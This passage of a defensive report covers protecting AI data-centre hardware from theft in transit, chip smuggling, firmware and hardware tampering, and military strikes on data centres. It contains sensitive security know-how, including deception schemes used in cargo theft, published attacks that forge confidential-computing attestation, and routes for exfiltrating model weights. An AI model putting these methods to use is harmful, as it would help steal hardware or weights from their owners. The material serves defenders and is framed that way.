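| All cargo stolen in the second quarter of 2026 (Verisk) | $304.6 million | about 550 | about 4,400 |
| AI cargo losses recorded by Overhaul (Rogelberg) | over $150 million | about 270 | about 2,200 |
| Data-centre equipment stolen since June (Tom's Hardware) | over $100 million | about 180 | about 1,500 |
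| Seizures linked to the Malaysian network (Tom's Hardware) | over $25 million | about 45 | about 360 |
| The Oakland load (Brink) | $11.4 million | about 20 | about 160 |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's computing stock. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.) As Rogelberg notes, Epoch AI does not attribute these chips to cargo theft. Even if all of Overhaul's recorded losses had been B300 chips, each as powerful as five H100s, they would come to less than 4% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate. Many thefts go unreported, but the true losses would have to be more than 25 times as large to match that estimate. Diversion therefore accounts for much more smuggled computing power than theft does, and a government that wants to limit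 a rival's AI should worry more about customers who divert chips than about cargo thieves.

### What stolen chips give a buyer

A thief would struggle to assemble a frontier training cluster from loads like the one in Oakland. If that load held 20 servers with 160 chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 600 such loads, and CargoNet recorded only 677 thefts of all kinds in the second quarter. Anyone who bought the chips would also need matching switches and cables, a building with enough power and cooling, and engineers who could make a mix of hardware work together, probably without the manufacturer's help.

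A company could still use twenty servers to adapt an existing model, run experiments or rent out computing time. The servers could probably also run several copies of a very large model, so they would be useful to someone who had stolen its weights. But a rival who stole a truckload of servers would learn nothing about how to build a better model.

The financial loss is small for a large developer. The Oakland load was worth about 0.013% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter. Delay may be the bigger problem. According to TechSpot, thieves allegedly stole 34,560 optical cables and 96 switch modules in transit from Mississippi to Texas in April 2026. Servers already installed cannot work as a cluster until replacement cables arrive. A shipper that guards only the trucks carrying GPUs may therefore fail to protect the parts that would delay the whole cluster if stolen.

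### Before the truck leaves

Shippers usually distinguish straight cargo theft from strategic cargo theft. Testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) defines straight theft as physically stealing cargo from a shipment. Strategic theft uses deception to make someone hand the cargo over. Overhaul says thieves used deception in 92% of thefts of high-value technology, according to Land Line. Most protection therefore has to work before anyone loads the truck.

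The shipper should begin by limiting who knows what is being shipped, when and by which route. Plain packaging helps, as a theft in Fremont, California, showed in September 2026. Thieves took two trailers, one with Nvidia branding, and found 40,000 pounds of sand that a self-driving truck company used for tests. But the seller, broker, carrier, warehouse and customer all need some of the shipment details, and thieves can get them from any of these parties. According to Verisk, criminals most often start with a compromised business email account, which they use to find valuable shipments and pose as trusted partners. A corrupt warehouse worker can supply the same information. Secrecy also becomes an excuse for weak protection. Shipments worth several million dollars often travel as ordinary dry freight, which is safe only until thieves learn what is inside.

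The next defence is to check the carrier and the driver. Registration numbers and proof of insurance are poor evidence, because thieves can use a real company's details or buy a company with a good record. An identity-checking firm quoted in FreightWaves' *Criminals target freight with fake IDs, spoofed emails and stolen identities* says a forged commercial driving licence costs $25 or less and can look perfect to the naked eye. The firm sells the remedy, a machine comparison of the document with a live photograph of the driver. A shipper can also refuse carriers that have recently changed hands, since investigators found recent transfers of carrier numbers in both of WIRED's cases.

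Identity checks fail when a driver uses his real identity but is carrying the load for thieves, knowingly or not. In a scheme called double brokering, thieves win the job under a stolen identity and then hire an honest trucking company to carry the load. A risk adviser quoted in Truck News says these drivers can have orders that look correct and no idea that they are taking part in a crime.

Shippers can catch some of these deceptions by confirming details through a second channel. Before releasing a load, staff call the carrier on a number already on file and check the company, driver, vehicle and destination. The FBI recommended this kind of independent check in a warning on 30 April 2026, as reported in Land Line's *FBI sounds the alarm about ‘cyber-enabled’ cargo theft*. The check fails if the number comes from the same email as the request, if thieves have altered the contact list, or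 if the shipper applies it only at pickup. CarrierAtlas, a trade website, describes thefts of $111 million of semiconductors in which criminals separated the escorts from the trucks and sent the drivers convincing orders to go to a different warehouse. Drivers should therefore confirm any change of destination in the same way, however urgent it seems.

CargoNet's figures suggest that checking only the carrier is not enough. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, incidents it classed as theft fell from 488 to 378, while fictitious pickups, in which an impostor collects the load, fell only from 165 to 158. Schemes using recently bought trucking companies declined, but those using compromised email accounts did not. Verisk does not say whether the same criminals changed their methods or one kind of crime simply declined.

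### On the road

A tracker can show that a truck has left its route. Many shippers rely on an application on the driver's phone, which a dishonest driver controls. An independent tracker inside the cargo is better, and two trackers of different types are better still. In the case of the $10 million load that NBC reported, investigators found that someone had apparently falsified the coordinates sent to the tracking application. A second device using a different source of location data might have revealed the deception. Thieves can also block a tracker's signal, find and remove the device, or move the cargo to another vehicle.

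Trackers only help if someone watches them and responds. The truck from Oakland stopped for hours at a time before investigators lost it. It is not known whether anyone was following it then, but an unexplained stop of several hours should prompt a call to the driver and then to the police. The monitoring company needs a list of permitted stops in advance, or it will get so many false alarms that it starts to ignore them.

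Escorts can deter an opportunist and call for help quickly. They failed in the reported California cases because the attackers needed only a traffic accident to stop the guards, who in one case included off-duty police officers, while the truck carried on. A second escort car would make this harder, at extra cost. The driver should also have orders to stop at an agreed safe place if he loses sight of the escort. That would help with an honest driver, including one who would otherwise follow a false order to change his route, but not with a driver who is part of the crime. Investigators believe the drivers were involved in both of the cases WIRED reported.

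### On arrival, or when the load does not arrive

At the destination, staff should compare the seals, the number of pallets and the serial numbers with a list that the seller sent separately. This can reveal a partial theft or a substitution, and it gives staff their first chance to look for tampering that occurred in transit. Shipping papers alone are weak evidence because thieves may take stolen goods to a transfer warehouse and relabel them. Cornell explains in Heavy Duty Trucking that televisions may leave as "electronics" and later become "freight of all kinds". Receipt checks cannot begin until something arrives.

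The shipper therefore needs a deadline for reporting a late truck. In the Oakland case, 15 days passed between the pickup and the police report, although Brink warns that the date of the report does not establish when the theft occurred. Thieves try to lengthen this delay. Keith Lewis of CargoNet says they send AI-generated pictures of a truck that has broken down or been pulled over by the police to explain why it is late. Such excuses are less likely to work if the shipper has a firm rule, such as calling the police if nobody can reach the driver by two independent means within an hour. The FBI also asks victims to file a complaint with its Internet Crime Complaint Center and to keep thorough records of the shipment. A deadline will still fail if the police do not have the serial numbers, or if the company keeps quiet about the theft to protect its reputation.

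Serial numbers can make stolen hardware harder to sell. After two pallets of Nvidia graphics cards disappeared from an airport in São Paulo, one of the cards appeared on a Brazilian marketplace with its serial number visible in the photographs, which linked it to the missing shipment, according to Tom's Hardware. A manufacturer could also refuse repairs, software support or firmware updates for any device on a list of stolen goods. But a buyer who has already accepted smuggled hardware may be willing to do without these services. Thieves can also sell the memory and other parts separately, or steal copper, which has no serial number.

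Several defences together can do what none could do alone, but only if they fail for different reasons. If four independent checks each stop half of all attempts, about 6% of attempts succeed. That is low enough to deter the crew in the earlier example at American prices, but at Chinese prices the shipper would need a fifth check. But if all four checks depend on the same broker's email account, a thief who controls it can pass them all. Splitting a large load between several trucks reduces what each theft is worth, although it gives thieves more trucks to choose from.

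### Chips that report where they are

Location verification would continue to protect a chip after delivery. It is meant mainly to detect diversion, and it does not require a satellite receiver, which would work badly inside a data centre. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply sets an upper limit on the distance:

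distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 600 kilometres from that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from a computer nearer the server.

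The method has several weaknesses. Busy networks slow the replies down, so a chip may fail the test even when it is in its declared location. An owner can also keep a chip offline, and then the only sign of a problem is that it doesn't reply. The test is too imprecise to show which side of a border a chip is on. Most importantly, it locates the chip, not the person using it. A Chinese company can rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without any chip leaving its approved location. A separate US Commerce Department rule addresses this by requiring licences, from 19 November 2026, for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

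### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some form of location check. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the Act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported or moved within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible at the time.

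The wording leaves the government a wide choice. The options include inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An inspector at an approved data centre can discover that servers are missing but not where they went, whereas a location signal might show where they are now, if they are online.

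The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. His recollection is therefore weak evidence, particularly as he wants the bill to pass. A better answer to the association is that the bill requires only feasible techniques. That limit may satisfy the industry, but it also weakens the rule, since the Commerce Department could decide that only inspections are feasible.

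Others think the bill asks for too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, objects to the bill's "periodic" inspections. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence, so she wants them to arrive at random or with very little notice. The word "periodic" allows surprise visits but does not require them. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait, though she acknowledges that this is a maximum, and the Commerce Department could act sooner.

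The bill has a gap on cargo theft that its critics have not emphasised. The requirement in the committee's version applies to chips that are exported or transferred abroad, so it would not cover a server stolen on a road in California on its way to an American customer. If manufacturers built location checks into every chip to avoid making two versions, stolen servers might also be detected when they came online abroad. If the Commerce Department instead chose inspections of foreign data centres, the stolen servers would contain nothing to report their position.

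The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that in November the Senate's version contained all three, and that the Trump administration had discussed them with lawmakers but not endorsed them. On 3 December an advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

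Later that day, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the three measures in the final text with few changes, according to Eastland, who cites unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. After that, the Commerce Department would have to choose a mechanism and put it into effect, so shippers cannot expect much help from the Act before late 2027 unless the department moves faster than the committee's version requires.

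## Check hardware and firmware before and after installation

A server can arrive with intact seals and the right serial numbers and still contain altered parts or firmware. The buyer's own staff then bring it past security and connect it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists such attacks among the neglected threats to AI data centres. The report draws on 21 experts and also covers tampering with cables, cooling and power equipment.

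### Where an attacker can make the change

| Stage | Who has the opportunity | What one change could reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip engineers, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks | Every unit of a product | Years of lead time, and colleagues who review the design |
| Manufacture | Staff at chip, memory and board factories | A batch or more | The product must still pass its tests |
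| Assembly | Server makers and their subcontractors | One customer's order, or several | Final inspection |
| Transit | Freight and warehouse staff, customs officers, thieves | One shipment | Little time, and seals to restore |
| Repair | Technicians, outside workshops, dealers in spare parts | A few machines | Small reach |

An attacker can alter firmware at most of these stages, or later over a network. Changing a finished chip's circuits is much harder. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the features of advanced chips are too small for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve. Someone who intercepts a truck would more plausibly replace firmware or add a part to a circuit board.

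A spy might prefer tampering with hardware or firmware to a break-in because one change can reach thousands of machines and stay hidden for years. Malicious firmware runs beneath the operating system, so it can survive when the owner wipes the disks and reinstalls the software.

An attacker who changes a chip's design, however, must wait years for the chip to reach a data centre, and the target may buy a different product in the meantime. An attacker at a factory may not know which servers will go to an AI developer and which to a bank, so he has to alter many to be sure of reaching the right one. Each extra altered server raises the risk of discovery. Suppose the owner of an altered server has one chance in a thousand of noticing the change in a given year. If the attacker alters 10 servers, the chance of discovery within the year is 1%. If he alters 1,000, it is 63%, and one discovery would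 prompt all the factory's customers to search for other altered servers.

A network without outside connections would make it hard for the hidden part to send out model weights, although the part could still corrupt or stop a training run.

### Documented tampering and disputed claims

The best-documented case of tampering in transit involved the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. An internal document from 2010, which Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2014, describes how NSA staff diverted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the packages on to the buyers. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon because Israeli agents had sold Hezbollah devices with explosives hidden in the batteries. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious. Neither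 case involved AI hardware, but they show that states have intercepted goods and supplied altered ones, and that a buyer's inspection can miss the tampering.

The evidence for the most famous claim about servers is much weaker. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on motherboards from Supermicro, an American server maker, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its report and published a second one in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Planners should therefore treat the story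 as an unproven example of a technically possible attack.

### The management network

Most servers contain a small controller that keeps running when the server is switched off. Operators connect these controllers through a separate management network so that a few people can start, update and monitor thousands of machines remotely.

An intruder who takes over the central management computer, or an account with authority over it, can send commands or altered firmware to every machine it serves, and could switch off a whole cluster at once. A single tampered controller may also give an intruder a way to reach the others if the network lets controllers contact each other. Security software on the servers might not detect the attack, because it runs in the operating system and the controllers work independently of it.

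IAPS warns that thieves could also send weights out through the management network instead of the main network. An operator that limits bandwidth only on the main network leaves this faster route open. At one gigabit per second, two terabytes of weights could be sent out in about four and a half hours. If hardware limited the management connection to one megabit per second, the same theft would take six months.

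In guidance last updated in March 2026, the NSA and partner agencies in seven other countries recommend separate management networks with their own authentication and auditing. They also recommend signed drivers and firmware, logging, and verified boot, in which a computer checks its software before starting it. The guidance deals mostly with data, models and software, and has only a few lines on hardware because the agencies consider most hardware risks similar to those of ordinary computers. They note, however, that AI accelerators give attackers extra ways in through their drivers and firmware.

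An intruder who gets into a separate management network can still spread through it. To limit this, the operator can divide the network so that each controller can reach only the management computer, and can require two people to approve a firmware update. It can also install updates on ten machines, then a hundred, before the rest. Installing in stages slows urgent repairs, but a bad update then disables ten machines instead of the whole cluster.

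### Signatures, attestation and confidential computing

To sign firmware, the manufacturer uses a secret key to produce a digital signature from the code. The device holds the matching public key and rejects any firmware whose signature fails the check. An attacker who changes even one character of the code would need the secret key to produce a signature the device accepts.

Attestation lets a remote verifier check what firmware a device is running. As the device starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of its firmware. The verifier sends the device a random number, and the device signs this number and the fingerprint together, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer.

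Confidential computing uses attestation to protect a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this to its GPUs. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, the hardware encrypts the links to the processor and to other GPUs, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation reports from both the processor and the GPU pass. A developer that rents servers could in principle use this to keep its weights secret from the servers' owner.

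Checking firmware signatures and fingerprints does not prove that a server is unaltered. A signature shows who approved the firmware, but the approved version may still have a flaw. An extra part on a circuit board won't appear in the server's report because it has no fingerprint. If the chip that signs the report was altered at the factory, it could still sign one that looks normal.

Attestation may not show which server a client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let the client verify a legitimate server and then redirect the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented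 this attack.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level, notes that Blackwell GPUs rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection therefore undermines the GPU's as well.

### Attacks in the laboratory

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to observe encrypted data. They built the device for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. The attack let them extract attestation keys from Intel machines that were officially fully up to date, and run GPU work outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

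The processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an observer can recognise repetitions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, and says that fixing it requires a change to the processor's hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope for its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

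A cheaper device followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small board that someone can install in minutes, with parts that cost $159, not counting research and assembly. The board drops selected updates to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel servers, the researchers could open a protected program's memory and forge attestation, so that a program with a hidden back door passed as a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD servers was more limited and that no simple software patch is possible. Intel and AMD again replied that physical access puts the attack outside their threat models.

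That reply makes sense for a company that runs its own well-guarded servers, since *TEE Anchor* also observes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better. It is less satisfactory for a developer that bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, legal compulsion and tampering during transit or set-up among the ways to install their device. But an attacker also needs control of the server's software, and an inspector who opens the case can see an extra board next to the memory, unlike a change inside a chip.

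Other attacks need no physical access. Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, uses malicious motherboard firmware to leave AMD's memory protection incomplete while the server reports that it is working. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says this let the researchers read protected memory and forge attestation every time. AMD's threat model does cover untrusted motherboard firmware, and the company listed firmware updates for Fabricked. By September the same project had found another way to achieve a similar result, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how its researchers used only software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors, an older generation.

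These are demonstrations by researchers, and none shows that a criminal or spy has used the method. A passed attestation check still rules out many cheap attacks on firmware, but they do show that somebody who has handled the server, or controls its motherboard firmware, may be able to fake the result.

### What the SL5 draft asks of chips

Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Each accelerator would have its own identity and key storage, accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and control access to its own memory, with no way for the host computer to override it. It would encrypt data sent to other accelerators and check that every program has an authorised signature. Because the weights must be unencrypted during calculation, the draft also requires tamper protection around the computing cores and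 memory, which might erase the data when it detects an intrusion.

Signed programs can still leak secrets if a hostile host computer runs permitted operations in an order that nobody intended. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the firmware enforce an approved sequence, or that developers merge the operations into larger programs and verify those.

Buyers can't add most of these features later. Chip companies have to include them before finalising a design, so a developer must negotiate years in advance. The SL5 task force aims to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029, but lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by then. Tamper protection may be the hardest part. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including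 states, as an unsolved research problem.

### Checks before acceptance

Until such chips exist, a buyer has to combine several weaker checks. The first is to record the maker, model, serial number, firmware version and supplier of every part that contains firmware or handles sensitive data. The buyer needs this list to tell whether a part has changed, and to find the affected machines when a manufacturer announces a problem. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to identify subcontractors and distributors as well as direct suppliers.

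Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous assessment of suppliers, contracts that pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and more than one source where feasible. For most of this, they refer readers to existing US government guidance. Using several sources is hard for the main chips, because Nvidia and TSMC dominate their markets. It is easier for equipment such as the encryption devices on links between sites. The draft requires two of these in series, from different manufacturers, so an attacker who has tampered with one would still have to get past the other.

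Buying directly from the manufacturer or an authorised distributor reduces the risk of counterfeits. In TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, a researcher claims to have turned a cheap cryptocurrency-mining card into something resembling an A100 by changing factory settings that Nvidia meant to be permanent. Her claim about its speed rests on a single benchmark. If the method works, a dishonest dealer could pass off modified cards as better ones, and the specifications a card reports would be poor evidence of what it is.

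Before shipping, the seller can close cases and crates with numbered seals and send the buyer photographs of the seals separately. Seals reveal tampering by a hurried or careless intruder, but they offer less protection against an intelligence service, which can practise on identical packaging or bribe the person who applies them.

### How many units to inspect

When the servers arrive, staff can open each one and compare it with photographs of a known good unit, which should reveal an extra board. X-rays and electrical tests find less obvious changes but take longer. To check the chips, Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a statistical sample. This destroys the chips, and only someone with access to the original design can tell whether the images match it, so the buyer needs the chip company's help.

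If a fraction *f* of the units is altered and the buyer inspects *n* units at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is:

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^*n*

Here *d* is the chance that an inspection recognises an altered unit. If 1% of units are altered and inspection always recognises them (*d* = 1), the chance of finding at least one in 100 inspections is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Share altered | Units inspected | Chance of a find if inspection never fails | Chance if it misses half |
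|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

Inspecting a sample is likely to reveal a change to a whole batch but unlikely to reveal a change to a few chosen machines. If only one of 10,000 servers is altered, inspecting 100 gives a 1% chance of finding it. The buyer must choose the sample at random after delivery, because a corrupt supplier who knew which machines the buyer would open could leave those unaltered.

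Taking apart 100 GPUs would cost about $6.9 million, if each is worth an eighth of the $550,000 server described earlier. That is 0.1% of the price of a 100,000-GPU cluster. This seems affordable for a frontier developer, but a small company would do better to share the results of tests by the manufacturer or an independent laboratory.

Thiergart and colleagues also require buyers to test how a sample of accelerators behaves before accepting delivery. Testers should confirm that the host computer cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. The draft does not specify a sample size.

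### Checks during use, repair and disposal

Before a new server joins the cluster, staff compare its firmware with fingerprints obtained directly from the manufacturer. Cybersecurity News recommends accepting new GPU trays only after this comparison. Malicious firmware might report a false fingerprint, so for a few machines it is worth using separate equipment to read the firmware from its storage chip. Staff should repeat the comparison after every update and at irregular intervals, since an attacker may wait until the first check is over.

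New machines should first be quarantined on an isolated network without weights or valuable data, where staff can run test calculations and watch for unexpected messages. If servers lose their value evenly over four years, quarantining 1,000 of them for a week costs about $2.6 million. A patient attacker can outwait almost any quarantine, so testing the machines thoroughly for a few days is probably better value than leaving them idle for a month.

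Repairs can undo earlier checks, so a replacement board needs the same checks as a new server, and so does the original board if it comes back from an outside workshop. Two people should be present when a technician opens a machine that handles model weights. Storage drives should stay in the building even if the warranty requires their return, because the lost refund is small compared with the value of a checkpoint.

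When a server is retired, staff erase or destroy its drives and remove its identity from the list of devices that attestation accepts. Otherwise someone could buy the discarded server, extract its keys and use them to impersonate a trusted machine. For the same reason, a verifier should accept only devices in the company's inventory, rather than any device with a genuine manufacturer's key.

### Chinese components

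IAPS considers hardware and components made in China especially risky, though it accepts that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. A government can pressure factories on its territory and stop their exports in a crisis. IAPS therefore recommends that Western governments find out which data-centre components come from China and then move production to more trusted places. It proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chain and use its rules on technology imports and export licences to discourage Chinese sourcing.

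Whether a component is worth replacing depends on what it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of network controllers costs $10 million from a Chinese supplier and $14 million from another, and that successful tampering would cause $1 billion of damage. Spending the extra $4 million is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of successful tampering by more than 0.4 percentage points. A reduction of that size is plausible for a controller that runs firmware and connects to the management network. For a metal rack or a plain pipe, the reduction is close to zero, and the only good reason to switch would be the risk of an export ban.

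Delay can cost far more than the difference in price. The cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose roughly $140 million in value for each month it waited for a replacement part. Replacing suitable components in new designs, before ordering, avoids most of this cost. At sites already in operation, it usually makes more sense to isolate the Chinese equipment from the management network, inspect it and keep spares in stock.

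Country of origin is also an imperfect guide. A server from Mexico may contain Chinese parts from suppliers several tiers down, and the network equipment in the NSA document was altered after it left the factory. A buyer that pays more for a trusted supplier still needs to inspect what arrives.

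## Protect data-centre sites, their power and their cooling

Once servers have passed their checks and joined a cluster, they stay at one site for years. In 2026 Iranian, Ukrainian and Russian forces all attacked data centres, so planners now have evidence of how such buildings and their customers fare under bombardment. All three countries were already at war, so they risked little of the extra punishment that deters a strike in peacetime.

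### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A nearby drone strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, nobody had previously used physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

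AWS said at first only that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. The company confirmed the drone strikes a day later. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes AWS's statement that the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that water used to suppress fires had caused further damage.

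AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network. Customers can spread their work across zones so that it survives if one fails. In the UAE, the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services failed because they relied on the other two, according to AWS's status posts, which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces. The failures affected rented servers, file storage, databases and the customers' management console, so customers who wanted to move data out had to use faulty tools.

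The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments.

A second strike in Bahrain followed on 1 April. The interior ministry said crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. A single person who spoke to the Financial Times identified it as AWS, according to Pattanaik (2026) in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Amazon declined to comment, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Amazon has since acknowledged that a second Bahraini zone failed in April and that the whole region went offline, which supports the Financial Times report.

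Iran's claims from July have much less support. On 21 July its Revolutionary Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) notes that nobody could verify this independently. A few days later the Guards claimed to have destroyed another Amazon building there, and Newsit's *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης* (2026) found no confirmation of either claim. Any missiles that hit would have struck a cloud region already out of service since April.

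Early on 2 March, AWS expected the Bahrain repairs to take "many hours". On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports. Most customers had already moved, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS had begun advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first strike, a month before the second zone failed.

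Iran gave three reasons for the attacks. The Guards said they were targeting data centres that supported enemy military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026). They also told state media that they wanted to find out what part the sites played in such operations. They said the strike claimed on 21 July was retaliation for American air raids on a nuclear power plant under construction, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*.

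### Yandex's sites in Russia

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres in four days. All three belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, a large cloud business and services such as taxis and food delivery. Russia had attacked data centres in Ukraine the month before, at least six of them according to The Record, cited in Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026).

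| Site and date | What Yandex confirmed | AI supercomputers reported at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Sasovo, 8 October | Complete shutdown | Two |
| Kaluga, 9 October | Damage and partial shutdown | None |
| Vladimir, 11 October | Damage and complete shutdown | One |

Yandex uses the three supercomputers to develop its AI models. They appear to have stopped, but it is less clear whether the drones damaged them. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) says the condition of the two machines at Sasovo was unknown. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which relays an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, says all three were out of use indefinitely. In this account, the data centres cooled their servers with outside air, which carried soot from the fires into the racks and caused short circuits, and cleaning could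 take half a year. Infobae reports that a source quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant said replacing damaged equipment could take up to six months. UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet, and its headline claim of a setback lasting years remains unproven.

The machines were small by frontier standards. Galushkin, the one at Vladimir, had a capacity of 20.64 petaflops (thousands of trillions of calculations per second). Nvidia rates an A100 chip at 19.5 trillion calculations per second, so Galushkin's capacity equalled about 1,060 A100s. That is roughly 1% of the number of chips in a 100,000-chip cluster, and they are two generations older. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts almost no effect on the worldwide AI race, but predicts that Russia will struggle to replace the American-designed chips.

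Yandex Cloud had more than 64,000 business customers in mid-2026, and users reported immediate failures in banking apps, ride-hailing services and shops. The founder of a dating app with 8,000 users told Reuters that nobody could open it and that he could not reach his backup, which was also in Yandex Cloud. The same Reuters report, *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026), quotes an analyst who expected Yandex to shift some of the load to its other data centres unless the attacks continued. The attacks continued two days later. With three of its five sites damaged, Yandex called its remaining capacity unstable and advised customers to use other recovery plans.

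### The Stargate campus

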